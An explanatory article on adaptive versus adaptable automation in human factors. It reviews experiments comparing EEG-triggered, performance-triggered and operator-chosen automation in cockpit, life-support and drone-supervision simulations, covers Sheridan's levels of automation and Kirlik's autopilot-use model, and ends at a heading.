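# Adaptive versus Adaptable Automation: What the Experiments Show

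## What is the difference between adaptive and adaptable automation?

Adaptive and adaptable automation both allow the division of work between a person and a machine to change during a task. The machine starts the change in adaptive automation, whereas only the person can start it in adaptable automation. The distinction comes from human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with equipment, and much of the research on it concerns aircraft, air traffic control, military vehicles and industrial plants.

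Suppose a pilot is falling behind while trying to hold a marker on target with a joystick, maintain the fuel level in two tanks and watch a row of gauges for faults. An adaptive system could use electrodes on the pilot's scalp to record the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) and estimate from it how engaged the pilot is. When the estimate drifts from the pilot's normal level, the computer takes over the joystick task or gives it back. An adaptable system could instead give the pilot a button that hands the joystick task to the computer for ten seconds. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, built both versions in the laboratory, with students in place of pilots.

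### Who starts the change

Adaptive and adaptable automation both address a weakness of static automation, in which the division of work between person and machine stays fixed throughout the task. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of the flight management system, the computer that stores and flies an aircraft's route. If air traffic control changes the runway late in the descent, the crew has to reprogram that computer in the last minutes before landing, which adds a lot of work when they have no time to spare. In quiet stretches, static automation leaves people with little to do, so they stop checking the machine, lose track of what is going on and get out of practice.

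An adaptive system changes the division of work by itself. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, describes a cockpit that takes on more of the work when its sensors suggest that the pilot is overloaded, and gives some back when the pilot has too little to do. An adaptable system may be able to make the same changes, but only when a person tells it to. Under mixed-initiative control, either side may start a change. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) suggests that a person directing a swarm of robots might normally choose how much the robots do alone, with the system choosing only in special circumstances, such as a hard time limit.

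Authors use these terms inconsistently. In the taxonomy that the psychologist Mark Scerbo published in 2001, as Bailey and colleagues report it, a system is adaptable if the user starts the changes and truly adaptive if both the user and the system can. By that rule the robot swarm is adaptive, and a system that gives the user no control over the changes does not clearly fit either category. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, apply "adaptive" to any real-time change in the degree of automation, including one triggered by an operator's command. One of their examples is a General Electric reactor design whose operators choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic running, which is adaptable automation in the narrower vocabulary. Their conclusion that adaptive automation generally improved performance is therefore not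 by itself evidence for letting the machine choose.

For comparing experiments, it is useful to call a system adaptive if it starts a change in the division of work itself, and adaptable if only the operator can, whatever label the original paper used. Labels vary even for the ordinary autopilot. Vogl and colleagues class it as static because it runs at a set level until the pilot intervenes, while Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, calls it adaptable because the pilot can change that level at any time. Both describe the device correctly and differ only over whether flipping a switch counts as changing the division of work.

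The test applies both to taking work away from a person and to giving it back. Zhenji Lu and colleagues, who study automated cars, therefore classify a transition partly by who starts it and partly by who is in control afterwards. A car that takes over braking from a distracted driver and a car that hands steering back to one are both adaptive, but the driver has to do very different things in each case.

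### How much say the person keeps

Several arrangements fall between a button that a person presses and a computer that takes over on its own. They are usually ranked on a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, illustrates the two ends of the scale with a car. Putting the car into gear is near the bottom because the driver does it. The antilock brakes are near the top because they calculate how hard to press on each wheel without informing the driver.

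Sheridan later reworded the levels, and *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) reprints his 1987 version. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts without asking. At level 7 it always tells the person what it did, at level 8 it does so only on request, at level 9 it decides whether to do so, and at level 10 it tells the person nothing.

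Sheridan's scale describes how people and machines make any decision. Here we apply it to the decision whether to change who does a job, which may be at a different level from the job itself. In the button version of the pilot's task, for example, the computer does the tracking alone for ten seconds, which is close to level 10, but the pilot decides when, which is level 1. The scale gives five arrangements for deciding whether to change who does the job.

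| Arrangement | What happens when the pilot falls behind | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Nothing, until the pilot presses the button | 1 |
| Prompt | A message suggests handing over the joystick task, and the pilot still has to do it | 4 |
| Consent | The system offers to take the task and does so if the pilot agrees | 5 |
| Veto | The system announces that it will take the task and does so unless the pilot stops it in time | 6 |
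| Forced handoff | The system takes the task and the pilot cannot prevent it | 7 to 10 |

Levels 2 and 3 do not apply because they require a menu of options, and the only choice here is whether to switch. Free choice and a forced handoff are the plainest forms of adaptable and adaptive automation, respectively. Consent and veto combine elements of both, since the system picks the moment and the person can refuse.

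Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a similar scale for the authority a supervisor gives a subordinate. Its levels are no authority, monitoring, recommending, acting on approval, acting subject to override, acting and reporting afterwards, and full authority. Miller notes that a recommendation leaves open who will carry it out, whereas with approval the machine does the work once the person agrees. The same difference separates a prompt from consent in the table. He also notes that a right to override guarantees little by itself, because the person may step in too late or the intervention may itself upset the system.

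Automation can vary in which parts of a task it does as well as in how much it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages, modelled on how people process information. A machine can gather information, analyse it (by summarising or predicting, say), select a decision, or carry out the action, and each stage can have its own level of automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Its automation is fairly high for the first three stages and low for the fourth, so that a human keeps control over the firing. A change of control can therefore affect only some of the stages. For example, an adaptive system might start highlighting targets when the operator is busy, without changing who chooses among them.

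The trigger for a change in an adaptive system may be an event in the mission, a drop in the operator's measured performance, a physiological signal such as EEG or heart rate, a prediction from a model of the operator, or a combination of these.

### What the experiments ask of people

Many of the laboratory comparisons use one of two computer tasks. The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) combines simplified cockpit jobs, and the pilot in the opening example was in effect doing it. In the version that Bailey and colleagues used, the participant steers a drifting circle back onto cross hairs with a joystick, and the score is the average distance from the centre. The participant also switches eight pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons each, and watches four gauges. When a pointer strays too far, a red light normally comes on and the machine corrects the fault. If no light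 comes on, the automation has failed, and the participant has ten seconds to press the right key. Some versions add radio calls. Only the steering switches between manual and automatic control, so the fuel and gauge scores show whether people use the attention that automated steering frees.

AutoCAMS is slower and requires more diagnosis. It simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, in which automatic controllers keep pressure, oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. From time to time a part fails, such as a valve or sensor, and the participant has to identify the fault, order the repair and, if necessary, control the affected variable by hand in the meantime. The participant also has to log readings at set intervals and acknowledge signals on the screen. The help can range from an alarm alone to a proposed diagnosis to a fully automatic repair. Researchers can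 therefore use AutoCAMS to test levels and stages of automation that a joystick task cannot represent.

Mental workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, and the ratings combine into a score between 0 and 100. Bailey and colleagues gave out the form once, after the last of three fifteen-minute trials, so the scores cannot show whether workload rose or fell when control switched between the person and the automation. Other researchers track pupil size and heart-rate variability instead, or add a small second task and measure how much performance on it declines.

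Situation awareness is harder to measure. In the standard account, from the engineer Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what will happen next. In Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulation at random moments, questions the operator, and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. Hussein and Abbass point out that this cannot work in a real mission, because nobody can freeze the mission or know the correct answers in advance.

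Experimenters also simplify the method. Bailey and colleagues blanked the screen at the end of each trial and asked for the current readings on five displays, which tests perception but barely tests understanding or foresight. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation of robot vehicles that avoids freezing the task by including yes-or-no questions in the operator's radio messages, some about what is there and some about what it means. Two studies that both report "better situation awareness" may have measured different things.

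If people using the EEG system track better than people who do everything by hand, the cause may be that the automation is timed to their brain activity, or that they get regular breaks from the joystick. To separate the two, the comparisons rely on a yoked control, a second participant whose automation turns on and off on the schedule recorded from the first, regardless of the second participant's own brain activity. Both get the same amount of automation in the same pattern, so the only systematic difference is whether the changes depend on the participant's own state.

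When people request automation with a button, the effect that yoking isolates is harder to interpret. The yoked partner receives the same ten-second breaks without asking for them, so they can't choose a good moment, but they also don't have to watch their own performance, decide that they need help and request it. The difference between the two groups is the net effect of having control, and a result of zero could mean either that control has no benefits or drawbacks or that the two cancel out. The changes also come without explanation and at moments that suited somebody else, which makes the yoked condition resemble a badly timed forced handoff.

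### The case for each side

The idea that allocation should follow demand goes back to a 1976 paper by the engineer William Rouse. Bailey and colleagues cite it, among other works, for the claim that changing who does what may give the best match between the task and the attention a person has available. In a 1988 passage quoted by Prinzel (2003), Rouse wrote that help should increase as the demands of the task approach the point where the person's performance would become unacceptable without it, and that the aid should become simpler to deal with as demands rise. He concluded that the aid will probably have to start the changes, because the alternative is to rely on the person "whose excess task demands have created a situation requiring aiding".

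The main argument for adaptive automation is that people have the least attention left for noticing that they need help, deciding on it and asking for it when they need it most. The same reasoning applies to quiet periods. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* gives the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, and a bored operator whose attention has slipped may be no better able than an overloaded one to notice that something should change.

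There is evidence that the timing of help matters. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report a 1997 experiment by Brian Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers used a program that worked out descent paths for aircraft. In some periods the program ran throughout, and in others it came on only when traffic passed a set density. Pupil and heart measurements showed a lower workload when the program came on with heavy traffic than when it ran throughout. This supports Rouse's first requirement, that aid should rise with demand. It doesn't test his conclusion, because no controllers in the comparison as reported could turn the program on themselves, and if they could, they might have chosen the same moments.

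The case for adaptable automation starts from how people delegate to each other. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose that operators should delegate tasks to automation as a supervisor delegates to staff, in as much or as little detail as the situation requires. Their model is a sports team's playbook. The coach calls a play by name, and the players, who know what it involves, fill in the rest. Miller explains in *Delegation Architectures* that a supervisor who delegates this way keeps both responsibility for the result and the authority that goes with it. The supervisor also knows, at least in outline, what the subordinate is doing, because they have just ordered it.

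Advocates of delegation admit that it takes effort. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise Miller and Parasuraman's position as a trade-off between unpredictability when the system invokes automation and added workload when the operator does. Charles Billings and David Woods, who both studied automation in aviation, had already warned in 1994 that users may be unable to predict a truly adaptive system. O'Hara and Higgins describe the same trade-off in the control room. A change that the operator requests adds a task, possibly when there are already too many, while a change that the system makes adds no task but may distract or disorient the operator.

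Much of the disagreement is about how far better design can reduce the workload of adaptable automation and the unpredictability of adaptive automation. To reduce workload, Miller proposes a better interface. In one prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft, an operator could order an attack plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, and could go into more detail when there was time. But this is easier to do when planning a mission on the ground than during a cockpit emergency, and even a single keypress competes with other tasks for attention. Adaptive automation should be easier to anticipate when its trigger is something visible, such as traffic density, than when it is the operator's brain waves.

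The two sides also overlap. Raja Parasuraman helped write one of the founding papers on adaptive automation in 1992 and one of the main arguments for adaptable automation in 2007.

Proponents of each approach expected it to do better on nearly every measure. Bailey and colleagues predicted that people using the brain-driven system would report a lower workload, have better situation awareness and perform better than people using the button, because the automation would adjust to what they could cope with at each moment. Miller and Parasuraman claim that adaptable automation leads to better awareness, a more balanced workload and better performance, along with more accurate use of the automation and greater acceptance. The trade-off implies mixed results. Operators with a button should feel busier, and operators whose system acts unasked should know less about what it is doing. Performance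 should depend on which of these problems does more harm in the task at hand, so neither approach should be best for every task.

It is easier to argue that operators will accept adaptable automation than that they will accept adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that operators who take pride in their manual skill may refuse to let a computer dictate when they use that skill. According to O'Hara and Higgins, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan expect that people can accept a machine that takes over what they are unable to do or have failed to do, but will resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

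## What happened when the two were compared directly?

Researchers who have tried adaptive and adaptable automation on the same task have mostly found that people perform about equally well with either. The differences are in how hard people feel they are working, what they notice and how they run the system, though the findings on some of these conflict. Bailey and colleagues compared switching driven by brain activity with switching by button in a simplified cockpit. In 2012, Juergen Sauer, Chung-Shan Kao and David Wastell compared two kinds of adaptive automation with an adaptable kind in a simulated life-support system. Brian Kidwell and colleagues made a similar comparison that year with people supervising several simulated drones.

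### A brain signal against a button

Bailey and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each system, with 40 students in each. They left out four people per experiment who could not manage the tasks, so 18 people used each system and another 18 were their yoked partners. Everyone practiced for 20 minutes, then did three 15-minute trials of the MATB.

In the EEG experiment, the computer estimated how engaged the participant was from electrodes at four places on the scalp, using the formula

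engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are the strengths of brain waves in three frequency bands. Beta waves are the fastest of the three and tend to be stronger when people are alert, while alpha and theta waves tend to be stronger when they are relaxed or drowsy. Every two seconds, the computer recalculated the index over the previous 20 seconds and compared it with the participant's average during practice. It then switched the joystick task between manual and automatic to bring engagement back towards that average.

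Participants in the button experiment wore no electrodes. The experimenters told them they could press the space bar whenever they felt their performance slipping, as often as they needed to perform at their best. Each press turned on automatic tracking for ten seconds because that was the average length of an automatic period in the EEG experiment.

These are the averages for the four groups. Lower is better in the first three rows, and higher is better in the last two.

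| Measure | Brain-driven | Yoked to brain-driven | Button | Yoked to button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Gauge failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

The computer calculated fuel error only when somebody switched a pump on or off, so a high score probably means the person tended to leave the tanks alone too long.

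When Bailey and colleagues compared the brain-driven group with the button group, only workload differed significantly. The button group rated their workload 14.9 points higher, and a gap that large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand if the two systems were equally demanding. The button group also tracked less accurately, managed the fuel less well and recalled slightly fewer readings, but performance varied a lot within each group of 18, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The gap in recall was under four percentage points, or about half a question out of the 15 each participant answered.

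### The cost of deciding

Most of the difference in workload between the adaptive and adaptable systems seems to come from having a decision to make, and very little from having a computer that responds to one's brain waves. The people yoked to the button group rated their workload 13 points lower than the people with the button, and they kept the fuel much closer to its target. Both differences were significant. Across the two experiments, the three groups without a button rated their workload between 58.6 and 63.3, and only the group with a button was above that range.

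Even if the brain-driven group had more automation, and so less tracking to do by hand, that doesn't explain the gap either. Most people in the button group had the tracking automated for only about 7% of the time, or roughly three minutes out of 45, although some reached 40%. The button group's yoked partners got the same amount of automation, but their workload was close to that of the brain-driven group.

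Bailey and colleagues argue that the burden came from people having to keep judging their own tracking to see whether they needed help. Pressing the space bar can hardly have been tiring, since three minutes of automation comes to about 19 presses, or one every two and a half minutes. The extra task of self-monitoring would also explain the fuel errors, because it would have drawn attention away from managing the fuel.

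This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate self-monitoring from the other effects of having people turn on the automation themselves. For instance, the instructions explained how and when to automate, and the NASA-TLX includes ratings of frustration and of one's own performance. People who are supposed to turn on the automation when their performance drops, but mostly don't, might rate themselves more harshly or feel more frustrated. An overall score doesn't distinguish these effects from the effort of deciding when to automate.

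People may have asked for help more often when they had more to do elsewhere. In each experiment, the automation on the gauges failed in 10% of cases for half the participants and in 35% for the other half. In the button experiment, people with the less reliable gauge automation switched modes nearly twice as often as the others, but individuals varied so much that the difference wasn't significant. The group with the less reliable automation also caught more of the failures (91% against 80%), presumably because they had learned to watch the gauges.

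Bailey and colleagues also found that people who switched more often tracked worse and reported a higher workload. They thought using the button distracted people from tracking. But poor tracking could just as easily have led to more switching, since people who track badly have more reason to ask for help. Running the same analysis on the yoked partners would have helped to settle this, because they experienced the same switches without choosing them, but the researchers included only the people with a button. The evidence for the workload link is also weaker than it looks, because the reported statistics imply 54 data points, three for each of 18 people, although each person rated their workload only once. With one data point per person, a link of that strength would still be significant, but by a much smaller margin.

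### What the brain signal added

On average, the people with brain-driven automation did not differ significantly from their yoked partners on any of the five measures. They reported a slightly lower workload, detected more gauge failures and recalled more readings, but they were slightly worse at tracking and at managing the fuel. If adaptive automation is useful because it matches a person's mental state from moment to moment, the benefit should have appeared in this comparison.

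Delay is one possible reason it didn't. The engagement index covered the previous 20 seconds, while an automatic spell lasted ten seconds on average. The computer may often have been responding to a state that had already passed.

Earlier experiments with the same kind of system had better results, but they compared it with weaker alternatives. As Bailey and colleagues point out, Frederick Freeman and colleagues compared it with a version that did the opposite, pushing engagement to extremes. Prinzel and colleagues compared it with tracking entirely by hand and found an improvement of about 15%. Neither comparison shows that automation works better when it follows a person's brain activity than when it comes on at arbitrary times.

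The best evidence for the brain signal concerns people inclined to trust machines. Before the EEG experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to everyday automated devices, and the researchers split them at the midpoint into groups with high and low "complacency potential". High scorers recalled 54.5% of the display readings, compared with 73.3% for low scorers. The gap was concentrated in the yoked group. With brain-driven switching, high scorers recalled about as much as low scorers, which Bailey and colleagues take as a sign that the system kept the high scorers engaged.

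That reading requires evidence that complacent people in the yoked group did worse than equally complacent people with the brain-driven system. In their manuscript for NASA, Bailey and colleagues report only that the complacent yoked group did worse in the follow-up tests than the two less complacent groups. The claim is therefore promising but not quite established.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) claim more in the abstract of the final article, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (*Human Factors*), than in the manuscript. According to the abstract, the brain-driven system led to lower workload and better awareness of gauge settings than the button did. In the manuscript, the difference in awareness is not significant. The new wording suggests that the final analysis separated the gauges from the other displays, which included digital readouts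 and an indicator for whether the autopilot was on. If the researchers decided on that split after seeing the data, the awareness result is weaker evidence than the difference in workload, which appears in both versions. The researchers limit the awareness claim to the level of perception.

### How fair was the comparison?

Separate experiments tested the brain signal and the button, so students were not randomly assigned to one system or the other. The students in the two experiments may have differed, and only those in the EEG experiment wore electrodes. The yoked groups offer some reassurance, because their workload ratings were less than three points apart even though only one group wore electrodes.

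The ten-second limit is a more serious problem. People could not choose how long to hand over the tracking, so anyone who wanted a minute's relief had to press the button six times, with a change of control each time. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer spells, or spells that people could end themselves, might have suited them better. The button let people choose only when to hand over the tracking, because a timer gave it back. A switch that stayed on until the person turned it off would have been a fairer test, because a minute's relief would have taken only two presses and people might have found it worth asking for more often.

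The researchers also suspected that 45 minutes was too short, and expected the extra effort of using the button to begin to affect performance over longer periods. A later experiment, in which people controlled several simulated remotely piloted aircraft, supports the idea that time matters. It compared automation that physiological signals turned on, automation that people turned on themselves, and no automation. On the first two days, the share of targets people engaged did not differ significantly between the three. On the third day, people did best with physiological activation. This could be due to practice rather than fatigue, because by then the people and the system had had time to adapt to each other.

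### Four hours running a life-support system

Sauer, Kao and Wastell used noise to test whether stress changes which kind of automation works best. They trained 36 people for three hours on AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, and then tested each person in a four-hour session, partly in noise and partly in quiet. A third of the participants could change the automation themselves. For another third, the computer changed it in response to events in the task, and for the rest, in response to the operator's performance.

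None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance over the other two, but people with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and reported more confidence in themselves. Better results can't explain that confidence, so it may come from being in charge. An operator who is already working on the system should be quicker to notice when the automation goes wrong, but one who intervenes a lot also has more opportunities to make mistakes.

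The group whose automation responded to their own performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than both of the other groups. This probably wasn't because the computer acted unasked, since it did so for the event-triggered group as well. The type of trigger is a more likely explanation. Operators can usually see an event in the task, but it is much harder for them to sense when their own performance is about to cross a threshold. And if the computer steps in only when they are doing badly, every intervention is also a sign that they are doing badly. These explanations are guesses, and each group had only about a dozen people.

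Having to choose did not make people feel busier than having the computer respond to events. In the button experiment, by contrast, the people who chose had a much higher workload than those who didn't. The extra task of choosing seems to have been too small to matter in AutoCAMS. The obvious reason is that a person steering a drifting circle must take attention away from steering to consider whether they need help, while someone running a life-support system has quieter moments to think about it. Sauer's participants had also had nine times as much training.

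Sauer, Kao and Wastell conclude that adaptable automation had marginal advantages, and add that it may be easier to design. An adaptable system doesn't need sensors, thresholds or a rule for when to step in. If people perform equally well with either kind, an adaptive system needs some other advantage to justify it, such as a lower workload, but it didn't reduce workload in this experiment.

### Supervising several drones

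Ruff and Calhoun (2013), two of Kidwell's co-authors, describe the drone experiment in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the US Air Force. In the experiment, one person oversaw several simulated unmanned aircraft. The person's jobs included assigning new image requests to aircraft, changing their routes to suit, analysing the images that came back and, as a separate task, detecting changes.

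Kidwell and colleagues varied only the automation of the image analysis. In the adaptive trials, the computer adjusted the level of automation to the participant's performance. In the adaptable trials, participants could set the level themselves at any time in an on-screen window. Every participant tried both arrangements, so differences between two groups could not distort the results, as they could have when the brain signal was compared with the button.

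People were slightly better at detecting changes when they set the level of automation themselves, but slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level kept people involved and alert to unexpected events. They attribute the slower image analysis to the work of managing the automation. If they are right, the advocates of delegation were correct to expect better awareness, and their critics were correct to expect that choosing would take effort.

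Alternatively, people may have chosen less automation than the computer would have given them, and the extra image analysis they had to do by hand could alone have slowed them down. Comparing them with yoked partners, who received the same levels of automation without choosing them, would have separated the two explanations.

The history of the adaptive system in this simulator gives some reason to think that levels of automation differed. In an earlier experiment, which Ruff and Calhoun also describe, the computer raised the level far more readily than it lowered it. The system was meant to add automation when people did badly and withdraw it when they did well. People tended to do well with a lot of help, but the automation made it difficult to meet the standard for withdrawing it. They therefore spent much of their time at a high level, where people are more likely to become complacent.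 In the next experiment, the researchers made it easier for the computer to lower the level than to raise it, which kept people at lower levels.

Both versions improved performance on the image analysis compared with a fixed level. In the first of these experiments, participants also preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload. To test whether it mattered that the changes followed performance, the team ran a further experiment with 24 people. The level changed according to performance for one group and as time passed for the other. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. However, the performance-based group experienced more changes, so the comparison wasn't exact, and Ruff and Calhoun recommend repeating it with yoked participants.

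This is much the same result as in the EEG experiment, with a different task and trigger. In both cases, people did about as well when the changes were unrelated to their own state. Changes of any kind may help people stay alert, or the benefit of good timing may be too small for experiments of this size to detect. Neither explanation is encouraging for the idea that adaptive systems are useful because they choose the right moment. These particular triggers, at least, did not time the changes well enough to produce a detectable benefit.

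The most striking result of Kidwell's experiment was that more extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level of automation for the image analysis, at which the computer acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants tended to choose a medium level, at which the computer needed their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation very strong, but designing anything around it yet would be unwise. In their earlier experiment with only 12 participants, each of the five personality traits they tested was related to at least one outcome, and the pattern changed with the task and the level of automation. When researchers compare several traits with several outcomes, some strong correlations will appear by chance.

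An adaptive system follows the same rule for everyone, but people may use the same adaptable system so differently that they are hardly testing the same thing. Their average result may then not describe any of them, which is a difficulty for all experiments that compare the two kinds of system. In Kidwell's experiment, one participant could approve every action in the image analysis while another let the computer carry on. In the button experiment, some people automated the tracking 40% of the time and others almost never did.

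### Why the results on workload disagree

Later comparisons have not resolved the disagreement. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies from the decade after the three experiments. It cites a 2018 study by Park and colleagues in which performance was significantly better, and workload lower, with adaptive than with adaptable automation. It also cites another experiment by Sauer and colleagues, from 2013, in which overall performance was better when the machine controlled the allocation, but people had a lower workload, better awareness and more trust when they controlled it themselves. A 2017 study by Chen and colleagues found that neither kind maximised performance while maintaining situation awareness.

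The difference in how Sauer and Park measured workload can't fully explain why their findings disagree. Saghafian and colleagues note that Sauer's workload finding relied on self-reports, whereas Park's study combined self-reports with objective measures. But Bailey and colleagues also relied on self-reports and, like Park, found lower workload with the adaptive system.

The pace of the task is a better candidate, although nobody has tested it directly. Deciding whether to ask for help is most burdensome when the task has no pauses and the help is brief, as it was with the button. It should be least burdensome when the work has pauses and each decision stays in effect for a while. To test this, researchers would have to vary the pace or the length of the help within a single experiment, keeping everything else the same.

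The disagreement over awareness may be easier to explain, because the researchers tested different things. Bailey and colleagues tested whether people remembered display readings, while Kidwell and colleagues tested whether they noticed changes as they worked. Someone busy deciding how much automation to use could well be worse at remembering an oil-pressure reading but better at noticing that something has changed. The button group did detect slightly more gauge failures than any other group, but the difference was not significant.

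Saghafian and colleagues summarise the literature in a diagram that shows better performance with adaptive automation, and better awareness and more trust with adaptable automation. They warn that the diagram shows general tendencies, not the results of a statistical analysis. The three experiments from 2006 and 2012 only partly match this pattern, as the table shows.

| Experiment | In favour of adaptive | In favour of adaptable | No clear difference |
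|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Lower workload; better awareness of gauges (journal abstract only) | None | Tracking, fuel management, detecting gauge failures |
| Sauer, Kao and Wastell | None | More active management and more confidence; less workload, fatigue and anxiety than with the performance trigger | Performance |
| Kidwell and colleagues | Slightly faster image analysis | Slightly better change detection | – |

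## Why do operators fail to call on automation when they are busiest?

Asking for help takes attention, which a busy operator has little of. In the button experiment by Bailey and colleagues, most people automated the tracking only about 7% of the time. But leaving automation off can also be the right decision, particularly if it is slow to set up or helps only briefly. The evidence that people ask for less help as they get busier is weaker than the question implies, and in some experiments they asked for more.

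### What asking involves

An operator who is falling behind has to notice it, decide whether automation is worth using, turn it on, and then check that it is working. These steps compete for attention with the task that is causing the operator to fall behind.

To notice that their steering is getting worse, people have to compare the last few seconds with their earlier performance while still steering. Other kinds of monitoring get worse under load. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects several experiments for the US Navy. In one, Hancock and Williams gave 15 students a task much like the MATB and then suddenly made it harder. The students took longer to respond to lights and gauges (1.42 seconds, up from 1.30) and missed 37% of the signals, up from 31%. There is no signal when a person's own performance slips, so the change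 should be even easier to miss, although the experiment didn't test this.

Operators deciding whether to call on automation must estimate how well they would do alone, how well the machine would do, and how long the busy spell will last. People can misjudge their own performance even when they have time to think. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, asked 150 students to match package codes while dispatching trucks as they filled up. When the codes were harder to tell apart, correct matches fell from 93% to 81% and on-time dispatches from 63% to 57%. The students rated their workload slightly higher, but their confidence in dispatching trucks unaided hardly changed, and they were no more likely to turn on an alert that signaled when a truck was full.

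They made that choice before a block of trials began, so they weren't too busy to turn on the automation. They may not have realised how much worse they were doing. Patton also suggests that they may have seen no connection between harder codes and help with the trucks.

Giving the command can take one keypress or many seconds of programming, and checking the result takes more attention. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that people running a simulated plant checked automation more often if they did not trust it. Automation therefore saves a distrustful operator less attention.

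### When help costs more than it saves

As an invented example, suppose that steering takes up 60% of a pilot's attention, so ten seconds of automatic steering frees the equivalent of six seconds. The pilot spends two seconds deciding to ask for it, one second pressing the button and checking that it worked, and two seconds getting back into the steering afterwards. These steps take five seconds, which leaves a net gain of one second. If the decision takes a second longer, the pilot gains nothing.

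The three seconds of deciding and pressing also come first, when the pilot is busiest. If a second then counts as much as two seconds later, because a warning needs an answer, asking for help takes the equivalent of eight seconds and leaves the pilot worse off. A full minute of automatic steering would free 36 seconds in exchange for the same eight. Asking therefore helps when the automation steers for long enough, or when the pilot asks before the rush begins.

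Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, analysed a laboratory task in which this kind of trade-off seems to have mattered. In 30-minute sessions, one person flew a simulated scout helicopter in search of cargo and enemy craft, and also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions. The scout's autopilot could reach only 75% of top speed and burned more fuel than manual flight. If neither the person nor the autopilot was steering, the scout coasted to a stop. The experimenters expected people to turn on the autopilot before typing and take over again afterwards.

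None of the five people who did the task alone turned to the autopilot specifically when they had typing to do. Two left it on almost all the time, and one hardly used it. The other two used both autopilot and manual control, but were no more likely to use the autopilot when they had typing to do. Setting a destination and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while most of the typing took only 5 to 15 seconds, and some of it was urgent.

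To find out what people should have done, Kirlik built a Markov decision process, a model in which a person moves between situations, chooses an action in each, and tries to earn as much as possible on average. The situations were flying by hand or by autopilot, with or without typing to do. Flying by autopilot earns one unit per second. Flying by hand earns *M* units per second, but nothing while the person is typing. Kirlik assumed that typing takes ten seconds on average, that 40 seconds pass between typing sessions, and that disengaging the autopilot takes one second.

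If the scout earns nothing while the person is engaging or disengaging the autopilot, the average earnings from switching it on for each typing session are

earnings per second = (40*M* + 10 − *P* × *E*) ÷ (51 + *E*)

where *E* is the number of seconds it takes to engage the autopilot and *P* is the penalty for each second that the typing has to wait. Flying by hand throughout earns 40*M* ÷ 50. The table gives the results for a person who flies 40% better than the autopilot (*M* = 1.4).

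| Strategy | Autopilot takes 1 second to engage | Autopilot takes 8 seconds to engage |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the autopilot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always fly by hand | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Switch for typing that can wait (*P* = 0) | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Switch for urgent typing (*P* = 5) | 1.17 | 0.44 |

Switching to the autopilot took about eight seconds in the experiment. With that delay, the designers' intended strategy of switching between manual flight and autopilot was no better than always flying by hand when the typing could wait, and far worse when it was urgent. If engaging the autopilot had taken one second, switching would have been the best strategy in both cases. Without switching, someone who flies at least 25% better than the autopilot should always fly by hand, and anyone else should leave the autopilot on. The people who always flew by hand and those who always used the autopilot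 could therefore both have chosen correctly for their level of skill.

Kirlik (1993) built the model after seeing the results and could not measure the penalty for delay, so the model doesn't prove that the five people were making the best choice, let alone that they reasoned this way. It does show that an aid can work perfectly and still not be worth turning on. Kirlik presents the analysis as a way for designers to predict, before building an aid, how a well-adapted operator would use it.

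### Trust and self-confidence

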